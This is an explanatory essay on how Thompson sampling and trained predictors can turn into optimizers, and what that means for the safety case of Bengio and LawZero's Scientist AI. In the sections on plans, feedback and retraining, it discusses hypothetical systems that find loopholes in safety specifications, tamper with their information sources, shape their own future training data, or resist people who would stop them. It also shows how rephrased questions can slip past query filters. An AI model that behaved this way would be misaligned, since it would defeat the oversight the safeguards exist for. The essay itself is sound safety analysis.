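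With this repair, the posterior no longer depends only on the prior and the data. In plain Thompson sampling, the reward function is used only in the maximization step. Here it also changes the probabilities, so a program with the opposite goal would favour different hypotheses given the same data. That may help exploration, but it would be wishful thinking in a forecast. Scientist AI could not use this repair and still report the probabilities that its prior and data imply.

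The benefit of the tilt also depends on accurate sampling. Anand and Liaw (2025), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits*, tested it on eleven real and synthetic benchmarks. The tilted version generally did better than plain Thompson sampling when rewards followed a linear or logistic model, but tended to do worse with neural networks, where the samples were rough approximations. A stronger tilt helped when the samples were accurate and hurt when sampling noise dominated.

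### Being certain of the best arm

Plain Thompson sampling is slow to become certain which arm is best because it tests the alternatives less and less, and better inference would not fix this. With two arms whose success rates are 0.7 and 0.4, the probability it assigns to the worse arm being better falls roughly as 5/t after t rounds, so it takes about five million rounds to reach one in a million. Alternating between the arms would reach that level in around 300 rounds, but would use the worse arm half the time.

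*Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best Arm Identification* describes a modification called top-two Thompson sampling. The program draws a hypothesis from the posterior as usual and finds the best arm under it. With a fixed probability, such as 50%, it plays that arm. Otherwise it keeps drawing hypotheses until a different arm is best, and plays that one. The program therefore keeps testing the strongest alternative even when the posterior strongly favors one arm. *Bayesian Best-Arm Identification for Selecting Influenza Mitigation Strategies* (2017) applies the method to a decision where only the final choice matters, not the results of the trials along the way.

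This change alters only how the program uses the posterior, whereas Zhang's tilt alters the posterior itself. Jourdan, Degenne and colleagues (2022) showed in *Top Two Algorithms Revisited* that the first draw isn't essential either. The program can take the arm with the best average so far as its leader and still have a guarantee, if it chooses the challenger suitably.

### Why inaccuracy is not a safeguard

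A poor posterior can therefore make Thompson sampling much weaker. The regret bounds for exact sampling don't show that a large neural network would optimize well if someone used its samples to choose actions. A network that leaves out important theories could settle on a bad action and never get evidence that another is better.

Posterior errors that weaken optimization are not a reliable safeguard. Regret measures only lost reward, so a weak optimizer is not necessarily a cautious one. The shop that settles on the wrong price sticks to it as persistently as it would to the right one, and a program that explores too much tries harmful actions more often. Anyone who uses the samples to choose actions can also easily fix some of these weaknesses by adding a few random trials or some extra noise, without changing the network.

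Better inference would remove many of the other errors. The designers of Scientist AI have good reason to pursue it, because the system's forecasts, including its estimates of harm, need an accurate posterior. As inference improves, samples from the posterior will also become more useful to anyone who wants to choose actions with them.

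## Trained predictors that behave like Thompson sampling

Most of the programs so far contain a step that compares actions and picks the one with the highest value, so anyone worried about optimization could find that step and leave it out. This works less well with trained networks, because a network can learn the results of maximization without carrying it out. Some networks trained only to make predictions become Thompson samplers when actions are drawn from their predictions.

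### Predicting what an expert would do

Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, considered a designer who has a list of possible environments and an expert program for each one. The designer doesn't know which environment the finished program will face, and wants that program to behave as much like the right expert as possible. Ortega and Braun measured the difference in behaviour with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This turns control into the problem of predicting what the right expert would do next.

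They proved that the problem has exactly one solution, which they call the Bayesian control rule. The program takes action a with probability

P(a) = Σ P(a | m) · P(m | results so far)

where m is an environment together with its expert. The first factor is the probability that this expert would take action a, and the second is the environment's posterior probability. The easiest way to draw an action from this distribution is to draw one environment from the posterior and do what its expert would do. That is Thompson sampling, with a ready-made expert in place of the maximization step.

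In a bandit problem with yes/no rewards, each m is a list of success rates, and its expert always plays the arm with the highest rate. With beta posteriors over these rates, the rule is ordinary Thompson sampling. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Controller for Undiscounted Markov Decision Processes* (2010) therefore classifies the rule as probability matching. The formula contains no reward or maximum because both are built into the experts.

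Ortega and Braun simulated bandits with ten arms for 1,000 rounds. By the end, a mostly greedy program that tried random arms less and less often chose the best arm only 60% of the time. Gittins indices, a classical bandit strategy computed in advance, did much better than the Bayesian control rule at first, but the two performed about equally well by the end. The indices took several hours to compute, but the rule needed no preparation. In a maze-like grid of 49 squares, the rule earned an average reward of 0.358 per step, compared with 0.306 for the best of three versions of a standard reinforcement-learning method.

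The rule doesn't always converge on the right expert. The proof assumes a finite list of environments and requires their experts to be consistent. If two environments look the same for as long as the program follows the right expert, both experts must act the same way. Otherwise the program may never get results that distinguish the real environment from the other, and it could keep switching between two experts that act differently.

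### Mistaking actions for evidence

The Bayesian control rule updates its posterior on what the program observes after each action, but not on the program's choice of that action. A passive predictor watching an expert would update on both, since the expert's choices reveal much about what the expert knows. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why a program must not treat its own choices as evidence in the same way.

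Suppose that one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A program learns to imitate an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. Without this knowledge, the program can only pick a box at random. But in its training data, the opened box always contained the prize. If the program counts its own choice as evidence, it will be certain that the box it picked contains the prize, even though the correct probability is still 50%.

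The expert's choice depended on where the prize was, so it was evidence of the prize's location. Because the program's choice did not depend on the location, Ortega and colleagues treat the program's actions as interventions, meaning that they can affect what happens afterwards but provide no evidence about what came before.

They also tested this on a bandit with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the expert plays the best arm in 60% of rounds and each of the others in 10%. Suppose the program plays arm 3 and wins nothing. This result is three times as likely if arm 3 is not the best, so the odds of arm 3 against any other arm should fall to a third. But the expert is six times as likely to play arm 3 if it is the best. A program that counts its own choice as evidence also multiplies the odds by six, so the failure doubles them overall.

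The program that made this mistake settled on a wrong arm in two of three 20-round runs. In one of those two, it played the same bad arm 19 times and won five times. When the program treated its actions as interventions, it played the best arm in at least four of the last five rounds of every run. In the long run it would play the best arm only 60% of the time, because its expert does so 60% of the time and a program of this kind can optimize only as well as the experts it predicts.

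To train a network that makes this distinction, Ortega and colleagues have it predict the expert's next action and then draw an action of its own. The expert, who knows the hidden facts, reveals what they would have done, and training raises the probability the network assigns to that action. The network's own action goes into the history, but training never rewards or penalizes the network for the outcome.

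Recordings of experts are not enough for this. If the network's action differs from the recorded one, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Adding more recordings doesn't solve the problem, because one that starts with the network's action may come from an expert who faced a different hidden situation. Ortega and colleagues note that a language model has the same problem whenever it reads its own text, since the text it learned from came from people who had their reasons for writing it. They expect the error to be small when the observations are informative enough to reveal the hidden facts.

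### Predicting the best action

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network directly on the question of which action is best. They call it the Decision-Pretrained Transformer. Each training example comes from a simulated task whose best action is known, and has three parts:

- a record of past actions and results in that task
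- the current state, if the task has several
- the best action in that state, which the network has to predict

Training adjusts the network to maximize the probability it gives the correct label, as in ordinary classification. To use the network on a new task, Lee and colleagues start with an empty record, draw an action from the network's predicted distribution, add the result to the record and repeat. The network's weights don't change as the record grows.

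The clinic with two possible cure rates shows why this works. Suppose we simulate a million such clinics, 750,000 in which the new drug cures 30% of patients and 250,000 in which it cures 70%. The first two patients on the new drug both recover in 67,500 clinics of the first kind and 122,500 of the second. So 64% of the 190,000 training examples with this record are labeled "new drug" and the rest "standard drug". The network minimizes its loss by predicting exactly these shares. If we draw the next action from this prediction, the next patient gets the new drug with 64% probability, just as in Thompson sampling.

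Whoever prepared the training data compared the cure rates once for each simulated clinic and recorded which treatment had the higher rate, so the network never needs to represent or compare cure rates itself.

#### Tests

Lee and colleagues first trained the network on bandits with five arms, whose average rewards were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In 200 new tasks of 500 rounds, its regret matched that of standard Thompson sampling and of a method that adds a bonus for uncertainty, though nobody had trained it to explore. It also performed well when rewards were noisier than in training. When they gave it a fixed record of past actions and rewards and took its most probable action, it again matched Thompson sampling and did much better than picking the arm with the highest average reward in that record.

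The network can also outperform the program that generated its training data. In one test, each arm's average reward was a weighted sum of a few features, and a version of Thompson sampling that ignored this structure generated the data. The network learned to use the structure and had far lower regret than that program. It nearly matched a specialized algorithm that received the features in advance.

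Another task used a dark room of 10 × 10 squares, in which a program earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends on an unknown goal square. The researchers tested the network on 20 goals not seen in training. Given a record of random movements with an average total reward of 1.1, it achieved 61.5. When it had to explore for itself, it ended up with a higher total reward than a network trained by reinforcement learning specifically to maximize reward. It also learned efficiently in a three-dimensional room with four coloured boxes, where its only input was small camera images.

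The labels needn't be perfect. The network did about as well in the dark room when both the records and the "best" actions came from a reinforcement-learning program trained separately on each of 80 goals. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) treats the method as a special case of a framework in which one algorithm collects the records and another supplies the actions to predict.

#### Conditions for an exact match

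Lee and colleagues proved that, under three main conditions, the network's behaviour has exactly the same distribution as posterior sampling with the mix of training tasks as the prior.

First, the network must fit the training distribution perfectly, which a real network does only approximately.

Second, whoever chose the actions in the training records must not have known more about the task than the record shows. If the simulated doctors had already known which drug was better, their choices would be evidence, and the network would learn to treat them as evidence. In use, it would then treat its own choices as evidence too, which is the mistake from the example of the boxes with the prize and the frog. When Lee and colleagues trained a network on records that favoured the best action, it behaved more cautiously and no longer resembled Thompson sampling.

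The third condition matters only for tasks with several steps. A program that draws a new hypothesis at every step almost never reaches a distant prize, such as the one in the corridor, which required going right ten times in a row. To avoid this, the network must also receive the states and actions so far in the current episode, and in training, those actions must be the best ones for the task. In the corridor, going right is the best first move only if the prize exists, so a network that has drawn "right" once will then act as if the prize exists and keep going right.

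This looks like the same delusion, but here it is useful because it commits the program to one hypothesis for the whole episode. It does no lasting harm, since the program discards the list at the end and adds only the real results to the permanent record. The network in the experiments had no such list, so it only approximated posterior sampling in the dark room.

Because of this equivalence, the regret bounds for posterior sampling also extend to the trained predictor. For tasks with finitely many states, Lee and colleagues obtain a bound of the same order as the one Osband and colleagues obtained for posterior sampling, multiplied by a factor that depends on how much more common a task is in use than in training. If some task is ten times as common in use as in training, the bound can be ten times as large. There is no guarantee for a task that never occurs in training.

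This is the clearest case of a network that optimizes when used, although it was trained only to predict. However, the tasks were small, and each had a known answer to use as a label. Nobody has such labels for most real-world decisions.

### Generating the missing results

A network can also learn without labels for the best action. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) trains a model only to predict the next result of an action from its earlier results and any background information. In the main example, the actions are news articles, the background information is the headline, and the results are clicks.

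To choose an article, their program sets up a table with a row for each article and a column for each reader. It fills in the clicks it has observed and has the model generate the others one at a time, adding each generated click to the model's input before generating the next. The program then shows the article with the highest average in its row, records whether the reader clicks, and discards the generated clicks.

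If the model's predictions are correct, the completed table is an exact draw from the posterior, and the program chooses each article with the probability that it is the best. Suppose an article has no readers yet and its click rate is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The model gives the first click a probability of 1/2. If it generates a click, the probability of the next rises to 2/3, and after another to 3/4. If the first outcome is no click, the probability falls to 1/3. Each outcome makes the same outcome more likely next time, so over a long sequence the share of clicks is equally likely to end up anywhere between 0 and 1, which is the same as drawing a click rate from the flat beta distribution.

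Two simpler ways of using the same model fail. If the program generates only one click result per article and picks the article with the better result, it draws an outcome instead of a rate and never stops exploring. If it generates many clicks independently, each with the original probability of 1/2, their average will always be close to 1/2, and the program behaves like a greedy one. Cai and colleagues observed both failures in simulations. All three programs made the same predictions for the next reader, so nobody could tell from those predictions alone whether a program built on them would optimize well.

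#### How prediction error limits regret

Cai and colleagues proved that the average regret per round is at most

√(K · ln K / (2T)) + √(K · L / 2)

for K actions, T rounds and rewards between 0 and 1. L is the model's excess loss, which measures how much worse it predicts an action's whole sequence of results than a perfect predictor would. The first term is Russo and Van Roy's bound for exact Thompson sampling. The second is the price of imperfect prediction, and nothing else about the model matters for the bound.

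The proof shows that prediction errors don't multiply, even though a program that underrates an article rarely collects the data that would correct it. This holds if the results of different actions are independent, their order doesn't matter, and the tasks in use resemble those in training. But Cai and colleagues give an example in which a slightly wrong prior causes the same loss per round however long the program runs.

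With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the first term of the bound is about 0.034. For the second term to be no larger, the model's excess loss over all 10,000 results of an action must be at most 0.00023, which is very demanding. The theorem is therefore stronger evidence that better prediction improves decisions than that any particular model predicts well enough.

The method worked well even with imperfect models. In a simulation with ten actions, its regret was almost as low as that of Thompson sampling with the true prior. The news test used about 11,000 articles, with ten to choose from in each task. The versions that used the headlines had the lowest regret, but it was only modestly lower than that of Thompson sampling with a flat prior. The model's uncertainty estimates were also accurate for 2,280 articles outside its training data, while an ensemble of 50 networks did very poorly on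 the same test. Generating 500 clicks per article worked about as well as filling in the whole table.

*Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data*, by the same researchers, extends the method to decisions that depend on a changing context, such as which reader is visiting. Its program generates the future contexts as well as the missing results.

The maximization step is easy to find in these programs, because ordinary code picks the row with the highest average and the trained model only supplies forecasts. Cai and colleagues point out that the Decision-Pretrained Transformer models behaviour, whereas their network models the world. This makes their network more similar to Scientist AI, whose Predictor should also learn what is likely to be true rather than what to do.

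### Samplers trained on reward

Other researchers have trained language models to act as Thompson samplers by rewarding them for good results. They want to search sets that are too large to list. There are about 10¹³⁰ possible proteins with 100 amino acids, for example, so no program can draw a value for each one and pick the highest.

Menet, Terzić and colleagues (2025), in *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, train the language model to generate each candidate with the posterior probability that it is the best. Once the model does this, generating a candidate is the same as drawing a hypothesis and maximizing. A separate statistical model estimates each candidate's reward μ and the uncertainty σ of that estimate. Training adjusts the language model to increase the average of

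μ + σ · √(−2 · ln π)

over the candidates it generates, where π is the probability of generating the candidate. The second term favours candidates that are uncertain and rare. A candidate that the model generates half the time gets a bonus of 1.2σ, and one that it generates 1% of the time gets 3σ. After each test of a real candidate, the program updates the statistical model and fine-tunes the language model a little further.

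Menet and colleagues' regret bound has one part that matches standard guarantees for Thompson sampling and another for the gap between the language model and the ideal sampler. The first part depends on how much the program can learn about the rewards, not on the number of candidates, so it is still useful for very large candidate sets. To keep the gap small, they start from a language model that already generates sensible candidates and change it slowly.

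The experiments covered writing answers to frequently asked questions, finding heat-stable proteins and designing quantum circuits, using language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and 25 runs per task. The method found better candidates with fewer tests than seven other methods. One of these applied ordinary Thompson sampling to 1,000 candidates that the language model had generated at the start. It made good progress early but could only choose from those candidates. Faster fine-tuning helped at first, but then the language model lost much of its prior knowledge and progress stalled.

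*POETS* (2026) removes the separate reward model. It trains an ensemble of policies that share most of one language model's weights and differ only in small additions to the last layer. Each new answer gets a random training weight for each policy. On average, a policy's training skips 37% of the answers and counts some of the others more than once, so the policies disagree where data are scarce. To generate an answer, the program picks a policy at random. Training 16 policies takes only 7.7% more time and 16.8% more memory than training one.

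Each policy learns to maximize reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original language model. The ideal result gives answer a the probability

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β)

where π₀ is the original model, r(a) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Lowering β has the same effect as raising a GFlowNet's scores to a higher power: the sampler goes from spreading its choices to almost pure maximization.

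With a single policy, the method reduces to GRPO, a common way to train language models by reinforcement learning. *POETS* reports that the ensemble needed fewer tests than either GRPO or the method of Menet and colleagues to find good proteins, molecules and quantum circuits. The ensemble also improved training on mathematics and programming, especially when old answers were reused or there was little data.

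### Finding the goal

All five systems can behave like Thompson sampling, but the maximization happens in different places, so some take more work than others to redirect to another goal.

| System | Where the maximization happens | How to change the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian control rule | In each expert's policy | Replace the experts |
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer | In the labels, before training | Relabel the tasks and retrain |
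| Generated results | In the code that picks the highest average | Change how the code scores results |
| Fine-tuned language model | In updates towards high estimated reward | Fine-tune on the new reward |
| Policy ensemble | In updates on observed reward | Retrain the policies on the new reward |

The last two would be easy to recognize as optimizers from their training alone, because every update depends on how well the system's outputs scored. Consequence-invariant training is meant to rule out such updates, which would rule out both.

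The Decision-Pretrained Transformer's goal is much harder to detect in this way. Its training uses a fixed dataset and an ordinary prediction loss, and no update depends on the effects of the network's outputs. If the labels named the *worst* arm of each bandit, the loss would have the same form and the network would predict just as accurately, but sampling actions from it would lead to the worst arm. Finding the goal therefore requires looking at what the labels mean.

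A general predictor may not even need special labels. A system that gives accurate probabilities for statements could estimate the probability that the new drug has the higher cure rate, which should be 64% after two recoveries. A clinic that chose the new drug with that probability, and added each result to the next question, would be running Thompson sampling. The person asking would supply the maximization by asking about the "higher" cure rate.

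## How samples from a Scientist AI can reach decisions

A Scientist AI would supply only theories and probabilities, so somebody else has to turn them into actions. Bengio and colleagues describe how researchers could use the sampled theories to choose experiments, or a user could ask the system for plans. LawZero's current research directions include agentic extensions of its predictor, so neither use is only a question of misuse.

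Whether either route is Thompson sampling depends on what actions are scored on, who or what picks the highest-scoring one, and whether the system receives the results.

### The experiment cycle

In the 2025 proposal, Scientist AI samples theories that could explain the existing data, then samples experiments that would help tell those theories apart. People perform or simulate the experiments and add the results to the dataset, and the cycle repeats.

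An experiment's score is its information gain, the amount by which its result should reduce the uncertainty about which theory is true. For an experiment x, this is the average of

log₂ [P(y | x, θ) / P(y | x)]

where θ is a theory drawn from the posterior and y is a result drawn from that theory's forecast. The numerator is the probability of the result under the drawn theory, and the denominator is its posterior predictive probability.

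After the clinic's first two patients on the new drug have recovered, the program might draw the high cure rate and then a recovery. A recovery has a probability of 70% at that rate and 56% averaged over both rates, so the logarithm of the ratio is 0.33 bits. If the program draws the low cure rate and then a recovery, the logarithm is −0.90 bits. Averaged over all possible draws, treating one more patient with the new drug should yield about 0.11 bits of information, out of the 0.94 bits of uncertainty that remain. The standard drug would yield no information, because the clinic already knows that it cures 50% of patients.

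Working out this average separately for every possible experiment would take far too much computation. Bengio and colleagues would instead train a neural network to estimate it from synthetic examples, which a program makes as follows:

1. Propose an experiment, using an exploratory version of the experiment generator.
2. Draw a theory that is relevant to the experiment from the posterior.
3. Draw a result for the experiment, assuming that the theory is correct.

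The logarithm for that draw is the network's training target. A GFlowNet then learns to generate experiments with probability that increases with their estimated gain.

Like Thompson sampling, this cycle draws theories from a posterior, uses them to choose actions, and updates the posterior with the results. The main difference is the reward. Suppose that 20 patients have taken the new drug and only 6 have recovered. The probability that the new drug is better is now about 0.04%, so Thompson sampling would give it to roughly one patient in 2,600. An experimenter who cared only about information would give it to every patient, since the standard drug provides none.

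A preference for knowledge is therefore not automatically harmless. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that scientifically informative experiments can do harm, and the 2025 paper proposes that Scientist AI itself screen out dangerous or unethical ones. It also warns that a system might tamper with the sources of its information. The suggested remedy is to exclude such tampering from the permitted experiments and to treat the AI's own computations as outside the world in which the experiment takes place.

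The other difference is that the generator samples experiments instead of taking the best one. This difference may disappear in practice. Suppose ten experiments would each yield 0.9 bits and a million others would each yield 0.01 bits. A generator that samples in strict proportion to the gain picks one of the good ten less than 0.1% of the time. No laboratory would accept that for long. Cubing the gains raises the share of the good ten to 88%, and the design allows this because it only requires that the probability increase with the gain.

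Fornasiere and colleagues write that Scientist AI "neither performs experiments itself" nor desires understanding beyond what it can deduce from past data. This description fits the cycle if it refers only to the part that estimates probabilities, because the preference for informative experiments belongs to the generator and people do the laboratory work. But the cycle as a whole still seeks new information, whichever part we call Scientist AI.

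### Replacing information with potency

Most laboratories have a more specific goal than gaining knowledge. Suppose a team wants a potent drug and has three candidate molecules and two theories about how the disease works. Theory A has a posterior probability of 60% and theory B has 40%. Laboratory tests measure potency exactly. The last three columns give the probability that each method tests a given molecule first.

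| Molecule | Potency under A | Potency under B | In proportion to information gain | In proportion to average potency | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 50% | 41% | 60% |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 50% | 25% | 40% |

If the team only used average potency as the GFlowNet's score, the program would not be doing Thompson sampling. It would test molecule 2 a third of the time, although that molecule is not the best under either theory. For Thompson sampling, the program has to score the molecules under a single drawn theory and pick the one with the highest score. Both changes are easy to make, because Scientist AI already draws theories from its posterior and finding the highest of three numbers takes one line of code.

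After a single test of molecule 1, the team knows which theory is true. The information-driven cycle would then stop, because more tests of these molecules would reveal nothing new. The Thompson sampler picks the more potent of molecules 1 and 3 in every later round, because potency is still valuable when no uncertainty remains.

Researchers already run searches of this kind. In *Practical Bayesian Optimization for Scientific Discovery*, Chaudhry, Murphy and colleagues (2026) compared methods on 61 tasks from established experimental benchmarks, covering proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules. They used scientific foundation models, which are large networks, to convert each sequence or molecule into a list of numbers capturing its general features. A smaller model then predicted the property of interest from those numbers, and the researchers used a selection rule to choose what to test next.

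The most successful small models were neural networks paired with Thompson sampling, and an ensemble of networks was one good option. This approach consistently beat Gaussian processes, the classical choice for such searches. It also beat a language model that predicted from examples in its prompt and a generative model steered towards high scores.

Chaudhry and colleagues also varied the batch size, which is the number of candidates the program chose before each round of results. With the same total number of tests, smaller batches reached peak performance faster and found more of the best candidates. Smaller batches mean more rounds of feedback, so a good part of the method's strength comes from that feedback and not just from the quality of the initial model. The same should apply to a Scientist AI whose samples guide a search for drugs.

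Thompson sampling could also be used earlier in the experiment cycle, to train the generator. The "exploratory version" in step 1 needs experiments to practise on, and *Thompson Sampling for Improved Exploration in GFlowNets* offers a way to choose them. Thompson sampling directs the network's training to regions where its uncertainty is still high, whereas adding random noise wastes effort on regions it has already learned. On a 64 × 64 grid with many peaks, the network matched its target distribution sooner with Thompson sampling than with any rival method, using only about 15% more computation.

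### Asking for a plan

Bengio and colleagues worry more about plans than about experiments. They warn that sampling probable plans might mimic reward maximization, and that if a goal is hard to reconcile with a safety specification, the system may find loopholes in the specification.

Bayes' rule shows how sampling can have this effect. Suppose a user tells the system that somebody achieved a certain goal and asks for a likely account of the plan they followed. The probability of each plan is then proportional to how common the plan is, multiplied by how often it succeeds. The table compares an easy goal with a hard one.

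| Plan | How common | Success, easy goal | Share of samples | Success, hard goal | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 10% | 63% | 0.001% | 0.2% |
| Unusual | 9% | 50% | 31% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Extreme | 1% | 90% | 6% | 50% | 98% |

For the easy goal, the sample is usually the ordinary plan, even though the extreme plan is nine times as likely to work. For the hard goal, it is almost always the extreme plan. The sampler follows the same rule in both cases and never compares plans to find the best. Conditioning on the goal having been achieved favours plans that work, and this effect is stronger the more rarely ordinary behaviour would achieve the goal.

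This also explains the worry about loopholes. If few ordinary plans achieve a goal while obeying a safety rule, most of the plans that appear to do both may satisfy the rule's wording but not its purpose. People are likely to ask a powerful AI for help with the goals that ordinary plans don't achieve.

### One question over several rounds

A single plan involves no feedback. The 2025 paper's other warning is about a program that repeatedly asks what to do and then does it. The general question is "Which action is best for goal G?", and in the clinic it is "Which drug is more likely to cure the next patient?"

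The user doesn't need access to the sampled theories. In the 2026 version of the design, one component generates explanatory statements, and the Predictor, the trained part that estimates probabilities, can average over several sets of them before estimating a probability. The clinic would receive only that probability, such as a 64% chance that the new drug is better. Anyone can turn this into a draw by generating a random number between 0 and 100 and choosing the new drug if that number is below 64.

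If the clinic never adds results to its question, the answer stays at 64% and 36% of patients keep getting the standard drug indefinitely. If the new drug's true cure rate is 70%, about 71 fewer patients per 1,000 are cured than if everyone got the new drug. If its true cure rate is only 30%, about 129 fewer per 1,000 are cured than if everyone got the standard one.

Now suppose that the clinic adds each result to the next question. One possible sequence is:

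| Patient | New-drug results in the question | Probability that the new drug is better | Drug drawn | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 recoveries | 64% | New | Recovers |
| 4 | 3 recoveries | 81% | New | Does not recover |
| 5 | 3 recoveries, 1 failure | 64% | Standard | Recovers |
| 6 | 3 recoveries, 1 failure | 64% | New | Recovers |
| 7 | 4 recoveries, 1 failure | 81% | New | Recovers |
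| 8 | 5 recoveries, 1 failure | 91% | | |

This is Thompson sampling, with the clinic comparing, choosing and providing the feedback. If the Predictor's answers are accurate, the regret bounds apply to the clinic as a whole, even though nobody has rewarded the Predictor for a cure.

Goals that take several steps are harder, because a new draw at each step can leave every plan half finished, as in the corridor with the distant prize. Bengio and colleagues say that the system averages over theories unless the question assumes a particular one. A user could therefore avoid the problem with a program that draws one theory and writes it into every question until the plan is complete. This would reproduce posterior sampling for reinforcement learning.

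Feedback matters less when a system's training data already covers most of the relevant information. A Scientist AI trained on much of the scientific literature might therefore optimize very effectively in a single query on a well-studied subject, but it would need the feedback loop on new subjects.

### The dispute over agents and predictors

Critics of the 2025 paper have mostly attacked its sharp distinction between agents and predictors. The paper contrasts chess programs with classifiers. One critic replied that it would be easy to train a classifier to sort chess moves by quality, and that it would be an agent only because someone labels its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications".

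Suppose such a network learns from recorded games to estimate how likely each move is to lead to a win. A program that uses the network to play the highest-rated move will play well, while one that uses the same network to play the lowest-rated move will lose quickly. The critic is right that nothing inside the network has to change. But some further step has to pick the highest-rated move and play it, and the preference for winning comes from that step.

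Bengio and colleagues now say much the same. In their 2026 paper, they note that the Scaffold, the code that queries the Predictor and determines how its answers are used, may make the overall system agentic even if the Predictor is not.

A predictor can be useful and still be less of an agent than some other systems. The more sweeping objection, that a predictor is either useless because everyone ignores it or as much of an agent as any other system, is therefore too strong. Suppose somebody at the clinic secretly swaps the labels on the two drugs, so that patients get the opposite of what the program draws. An agent designed to cure patients would reverse its recommendations if it had information about the swap. An accurate Predictor with that information would still report the same probability that the new drug is better, because the swap doesn't affect which drug is better.

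This matters for safety because people could stop or redirect the clinic's program without the Predictor working against them, whereas a powerful agent with its own goal might resist. It matters much less for optimization, because most users will act on the answers they get. If someone asks which code to put in a robot and then installs it, the robot will do whatever the code makes it do, whether or not the system that wrote the code would have resisted a change of plan.

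### How much the safeguards block

The Predictor is meant to start afresh with each question, which prevents a goal from building up unseen inside it over many queries. Thompson sampling is still possible because it needs very little memory. In the clinic, the only memory is the list of results included in each question, which a nurse could keep on a sheet of paper.

Fornasiere and colleagues hope that, for public access, it may be enough to allow only factual questions and to bar questions about how agents would behave. This would exclude asking what an expert chemist would do to make LSD. It would not exclude the clinic's question, which is about two drugs and mentions no agent. Almost any question about what an agent *should* do can be rephrased as a question about which action has the better result. The researchers would also filter out queries whose answers are likely to cause significant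 harm, so protection against dangerous goals would depend on how good that filter is.

In the experiment cycle, people also carry out the experiments. This is a safeguard if they are willing and able to refuse, but it doesn't make the procedure any less of an optimizer. Thompson designed his rule for clinical trials in 1933, when no machine could have treated the patients. If doctors follow every recommendation, the regret is the same as if a robot followed them. The people running the experiments help only to the extent that they exercise judgement, which becomes harder as the recommendations become more frequent and more technical.

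In some designs, software also proposes the actions. *AI Safety* (2026) places Scientist AI inside a safety architecture in which an external scaffold receives the goal, develops a plan and proposes actions, such as installing a software patch. The predictor forecasts the consequences, and a separate layer checks the forecasts against safety thresholds before it permits the action. If the scaffold proposed a thousand patches and installed the one with the best forecast, it would be carrying out the maximization step, but in ordinary code, where an auditor could find it.

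### Retraining as a slow feedback loop

The remaining safeguard is the fixed dataset, which may not include anything that happens after deployment during a training run. But the 2026 paper allows developers to record later observations, including the consequences of the system's own answers, in a larger dataset for a subsequent run. The experiment cycle relies on this because the system could not otherwise learn from the results.

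So retraining does restore a feedback loop, and the loop can work well even when it is slow. Suppose that the clinic treats 1,000 patients a year, draws each patient's drug with a 64% probability of choosing the new one, and sends the results back only once a year. About 640 patients receive the new drug in the first year, which is easily enough to show whether it cures 30% or 70%. After a single retraining, the clinic would therefore choose correctly almost every time. The delay would lose it 71 or 129 cures in the first year, depending on which rate is true. Slow feedback is a bigger problem for plans with many stages, or when the world changes between runs.

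The loop needs more than retraining, though. If nobody uses the Predictor's answers to choose actions, new data only improve its predictions. Even when people do use them, the results enter training as evidence, not as reward. Suppose exaggerated warnings about a drug's side effects made doctors more careful and so saved lives. Reinforcement learning that rewarded saved lives would teach a system to exaggerate. A Predictor trained on the records would instead lower its estimates of side effects for carefully treated patients, because those patients had fewer of them.

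A critic has raised the possibility that a predictor might transmit information to its later versions through its effects on the world, which would appear in the next round of training data. Bengio and colleagues answer that training doesn't reward influencing future data, because each run uses only data that already exist. This removes the incentive but doesn't prevent such effects from happening by accident, since the system's advice will shape what people do, and what they do will make up much of the next dataset.

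It would be hard to avoid this by never retraining. Other objections to the proposal are that a system without feedback will make larger errors as the world changes, and that it cannot learn cause and effect from passive observation alone. The experiment cycle reasonably answers both, since the experiments are deliberate interventions and their results keep the data current. But each step that informs the system this way also supplies more of the feedback that Thompson sampling needs.

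Retraining could also reintroduce reward in another way. Suppose a company trains several versions of the Predictor each year and keeps the one whose customers did best. Even if every training run followed the rules, the company would be selecting predictors for the consequences of their answers. Bengio and colleagues forbid this, including choosing a checkpoint (a saved version of the network) by its errors after deployment. Companies normally choose between versions of a product by how well they perform in use, so a developer of Scientist AI would have to give up that practice.

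## What the safety argument covers and what a guardrail adds

The ban on choosing a Predictor by its results in use is part of a formal safety argument that Bengio and colleagues published in June 2026 and revised in July. The argument is about the Predictor, and Thompson sampling is a loop around a predictor, so the loop could still optimize even if the argument is entirely correct.

### Consequence-invariant training

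The ban covers the training objective, every update to the network, and the choice of which saved version to keep. It applies whether the effects of the Predictor's answers are observed, predicted or wanted. The Predictor may still forecast effects. Training can penalize it for wrongly predicting how many people will heed a flood warning, but not for the deaths that follow.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer who has to forecast his own match. He can make his forecast accurate by predicting defeat and playing badly. Training that rewarded accuracy after deployment would give a Predictor a similar incentive.

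Bengio and colleagues also give the idea a mathematical form. Imagine shuffling the possible futures in a way that leaves the past and every prior probability unchanged, for example by swapping heads and tails for a fair coin that someone will toss tomorrow. A Predictor Q is consequence-invariant if no such shuffle σ changes its answers:

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

A Predictor that gave heads a probability of 60% would fail, because after the swap it would have to give tails 60% as well.

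The exact posterior meets the condition because it is a ratio of prior probabilities, P(x, y, D) / P(x, D), and a shuffle changes neither these probabilities nor the data D. A useless Predictor that answers 50% to everything also meets it, so the condition does not measure accuracy. A half-trained network will probably fail because its errors will be lopsided. Bengio and colleagues therefore require only that training treat a Predictor and its shuffled counterpart alike, and they concede that even this is hard to check from the outside.

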